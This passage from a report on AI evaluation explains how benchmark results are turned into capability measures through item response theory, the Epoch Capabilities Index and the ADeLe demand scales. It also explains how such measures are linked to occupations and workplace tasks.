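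These categories sometimes overlap, since 198 benchmark authors had more than one affiliation. Of those, 21.8% belonged to both a university and a company, so hybrid groups exist among the people who create benchmarks as well as among those who submit results.

Influence over benchmarks is also geographically concentrated. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) compared a Stanford database of AI models with a registry of benchmarks. Model development had spread to more countries and organisations, but three countries still produced 83% of benchmark outputs. In a simulation, concentration fell when more new benchmarks were added, although adding them quickly could make it harder for researchers to coordinate on shared tests. The 2025 announcements illustrate this problem, as they used 231 benchmarks, few of which allow a comparison between developers.

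## Can benchmark results be turned into measures of capability?

Researchers can estimate capabilities from benchmark results, and some of these estimates predict fairly well how a system will do on new questions. But the methods need much more complete data than the AI Collaboratory had, and researchers still disagree about how many capabilities there are to measure.

In the ECAI paper, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues described the Collaboratory's central idea as a duality between tasks and systems, with capabilities as "the latent variables that connect them". A system's ability and a task's difficulty should together largely explain the system's result on that task. With estimates of both, researchers could predict how a system that had succeeded on task A would probably do on task B.

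### How item response theory works

Item response theory links ability and difficulty through a curve. In the two-parameter version, the probability P that a system succeeds at a task is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The task's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at any task whose difficulty equals its ability.

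Suppose a system has an ability of 1 and a task has a difficulty of 0. The system's chance of success is 73% if the task's discrimination is 1, and 88% if it is 2. For a weaker system with an ability of −1, the chances are 27% and 12%. The task with the higher discrimination therefore separates the two systems more clearly.

Now suppose task B has a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1. The stronger system's chance of success drops to 12%, so its good result on the easier task is little reason to trust it with task B.

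Nobody knows θ, a or b in advance, so a program has to estimate them from a table of results. A common procedure starts with a rough guess at each system's ability, such as its number of successes. It uses these guesses to estimate a and b for each task, uses the task estimates to improve the ability estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. If no system has taken a task, the procedure can't estimate the task's difficulty, so it can't predict any system's result on it.

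### Four indicators from video games

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied the theory to two collections of video games. They added a fourth indicator, generality, to difficulty, discrimination and ability. Generality measures whether a system is consistently good at easy tasks and bad at hard ones.

One collection was the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari games, with results on about 40 techniques from about a dozen papers. The other was the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 games. Each program tried each game's five levels five times, for a total of 28,175 attempts. Success meant at least matching the human score in the Atari games and winning at least as often as losing in the competition.

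The researchers discarded Atari papers that did not cover the 49 games most papers reported, which left an almost full table, unlike the Collaboratory's. They also dropped eight games that every technique had passed or every technique had failed, since such games can't distinguish between techniques.

Of the remaining 41 Atari games, 37 had positive discrimination. On the other four, weaker techniques tended to do better than stronger ones. One of the four was *Tennis*, in which a program can avoid losing points by never serving. *Tennis* had the highest difficulty estimate of all the Atari games, 8.22, but its discrimination was −0.13. With these values, the formula gives a program of average ability (θ = 0) a 74% chance of success, so a difficulty estimate can badly mislead readers who ignore the discrimination.

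To calculate generality, the researchers group tasks of similar difficulty, find the variance of the system's scores within each group, and divide 1 by the sum of the variances. Suppose two programs each play two easy games and two hard ones, and both win two games, so their average scores are the same. The first wins both easy games and loses both hard ones, so its scores don't vary within either group and its generality is infinite. The second wins one easy game and one hard game. Its variance is 0.25 in each group, so its generality is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2.

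Generality has to be read together with ability because it does not measure quality. A program that loses every game also has infinite generality.

The ability estimates ranked the techniques almost exactly as their average scores did, so the model was more useful for learning about the games. The researchers used the steepness of each technique's curve as a stand-in for generality and found no clear correlation between generality and ability (−0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition). They took this as reassuring evidence that progress had not come from more specialised systems. But with only 23 programs in the competition, the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.39, so a moderate trade-off between generality and ability is still possible.

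### Linking benchmarks to abilities and jobs

Another approach is to ask experts which abilities each benchmark requires. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, including Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, did this in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021) to estimate which jobs AI would affect. They linked 328 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, such as visual processing, planning and communication. They then linked the same abilities to 59 work tasks and, through those, to 119 occupations.

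Six annotators marked the abilities that each work task absolutely required, discussed their answers and then marked the abilities again. An ability counted if at least two of the six had marked it. All six marked comprehension and communication for writing letters and emails. For advanced maths and statistics, all six marked quantitative reasoning and only two marked memory, but both abilities counted equally. A group of AI researchers linked the benchmarks to the abilities.

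The team scored each occupation by multiplying its reliance on each ability by the amount of AI research on that ability and adding up the results. Office clerks, doctors and teachers scored higher for AI exposure than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants, and exposure tended to rise with pay. Tolan and colleagues stressed that exposure might change a job without replacing the worker.

The study used the Collaboratory's catalogue of benchmarks but not its scores. The team measured research on each benchmark by counting the documents about it in AI Topics, an online archive of AI news and papers, because they saw no sound way to compare progress across benchmarks with different metrics. The Collaboratory's founders had hoped to make such comparisons possible, so their own use of document counts suggests that the database was still far from measuring capability.

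Document counts measure attention, and people can write a lot about a problem that no system can solve. Tolan and colleagues acknowledged that research activity was not necessarily a good guide to future progress. When they repeated the count with Google searches, the two measures correlated at only 0.43, though this rose to 0.68 when they excluded benchmarks with almost no searches. Their exposure scores correlated at below 0.5 with those from each of three other studies.

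### Why the estimates are unstable

Abilities estimated with item response theory depend on which systems and tasks are included. Adding new systems can change the difficulty estimates, which changes the ability estimates for older systems even though nobody has retested them. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that this is hard to interpret in single-player games, where a new rival does not change how well a program plays.

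The pool of systems even affects how many abilities researchers find. The ADeLe Team, which includes Hernández-Orallo, cites three analyses of language models, which found one, two and three underlying abilities respectively. Such analyses can detect an ability only if the systems differ in it. If every system in the pool can read English, reading will not show up as a separate ability, however many tasks depend on it.

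Experts can avoid this problem by choosing the abilities in advance, but many different lists are defensible, as the Collaboratory recognised by including competing hierarchies. The OECD's 2025 capability indicators use yet another list, and experts judge each AI system's level rather than calculating it from test results. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of list matters little if researchers then check how well it predicts results. This is sensible because it replaces an argument about definitions with a question people can test.

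Benchmarks also may not measure what they are supposed to. The JRC's 2025 review of benchmarking, which Gómez co-wrote, raised this problem, and the ADeLe Team has since measured it for 14 benchmarks. The team compared the abilities that each benchmark's designers said it measured with those its questions actually measured. The overlap was 0% for nine benchmarks, and the highest was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. The percentage appears to be the number of abilities on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

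This standard is strict because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if its questions demand that ability at a range of levels. A benchmark with a score of 0% may therefore still be useful, but its results are harder to interpret. For example, one civil service exam is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also place considerable demands on several other abilities, so a low score could come from a weakness in any of them.

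### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI has used a method closely related to item response theory to put many benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which is behind the group's Epoch Capabilities Index. The method uses the same curve as above, but with a model's benchmark score in place of its probability of success. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has a single capability value.

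The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 connect all three, so a model tested only on benchmark 1 can be compared with one tested only on benchmark 3. This requires plenty of overlap. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations and a far larger share than in the Collaboratory. They achieved this partly by using Epoch AI's own test results and partly by excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The Collaboratory's average agent had too few results to be included under that rule.

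The fitted curves explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The curves had been fitted to these same scores, which are easier to match than new ones. The researchers also compared the capability values with models' "time horizons", which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability values explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

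The index drew on 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. These two values are arbitrary, so they do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and chose one for simplicity. The choice has some support, since Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. But some of this agreement probably comes from general progress over time. Newer models tend to beat older ones at most things, much as older children tend to have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies, and this doesn't prove that one ability explains all the results.

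The index alone doesn't show some strengths and weaknesses that matter when choosing a model. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the single number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and "legacy QA". "Legacy QA" sounds more like a group of old question-answering tests than an ability. Adding dimensions did not remove the instability, since four of the ten runs reached a somewhat different solution.

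### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rated the questions first, so that a model's measured ability would not depend on which other models they tested. Their method, ADeLe, is short for "annotated demand levels", and Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed are among its authors. *Nature* published the study in 2026, but the figures below come from the March 2025 preprint.

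ADeLe builds directly on the work on occupations. Tolan and colleagues recorded only whether a task needed an ability, while ADeLe rates how much of that ability a question requires, from 0 to 5 and above. Of its 18 scales, 11 cover cognitive abilities and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, since these can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, putting ten easy sums in one question gives a model more chances to make a mistake without making the maths harder.

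GPT-4o, a language model, rated how much each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks demands on each scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, using only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

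Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding another model to the study would not change its ability either.

The researchers next used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. They measured accuracy with AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor rated a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks.

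For comparison, the team trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It matched ADeLe on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new tasks, and did much worse on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the ADeLe predictor took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

The figure for new benchmarks is the most relevant to the Collaboratory's question about tasks A and B. An AUROC of 0.75 is far better than guessing, but it means ranking about one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This is a weakness because many of today's leading models are reasoning models.

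GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested, and it was the most predictable on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.88. The ratings probably did not favour it by much, because Llama-3.1-405B had no part in them and came close, at 0.87.

The scales also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. According to the ADeLe Team, reasoning tests require very different levels of reasoning, so a model can pass one and fail another. Some abilities are harder to assess because few questions require them. For instance, reasoning models did better at working out what people believe or intend, but this finding is based on only about 300 questions.

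The published version of ADeLe covers only text and has too few hard questions. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, and newer models have since overtaken the strongest one in the study, OpenAI's o1. The scales can extend beyond level 5, but researchers still have to find questions hard enough for the higher levels. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build new versions.

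ADeLe also requires data on which individual questions a model got right. Leaderboards usually publish only an average, and the Collaboratory stored one overall value for each result, so researchers could not have calculated ADeLe abilities from its database without the original test data.

### From measured abilities back to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, again including Hernández-Orallo, returned to the question of jobs in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), with measured capabilities instead of document counts. They applied ADeLe's rating method to 19,535 questions, but with a different list of 18 capabilities.

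They dropped two capabilities because the two language models rating the questions gave inconsistent ratings for them. They then merged the remaining 16 into eight, since questions that required one capability often required certain others. Even a carefully chosen list of capabilities may therefore contain distinctions that existing benchmarks can't measure.

The team used the results to profile six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields what their work required. For each of their main activities, employees chose the five most essential capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The team combined these points with each system's capabilities to score how well the system suited the activity.

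The scores can't show whether a system is good enough for a job, because employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Memory might be very important in a job that needs only a little of it. Scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, and different kinds of work relied on a similar core of capabilities. The scores may therefore be more useful for deciding which work to try with AI than for choosing between systems. Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to pick promising candidates for a pilot, which an organisation would still have to run.
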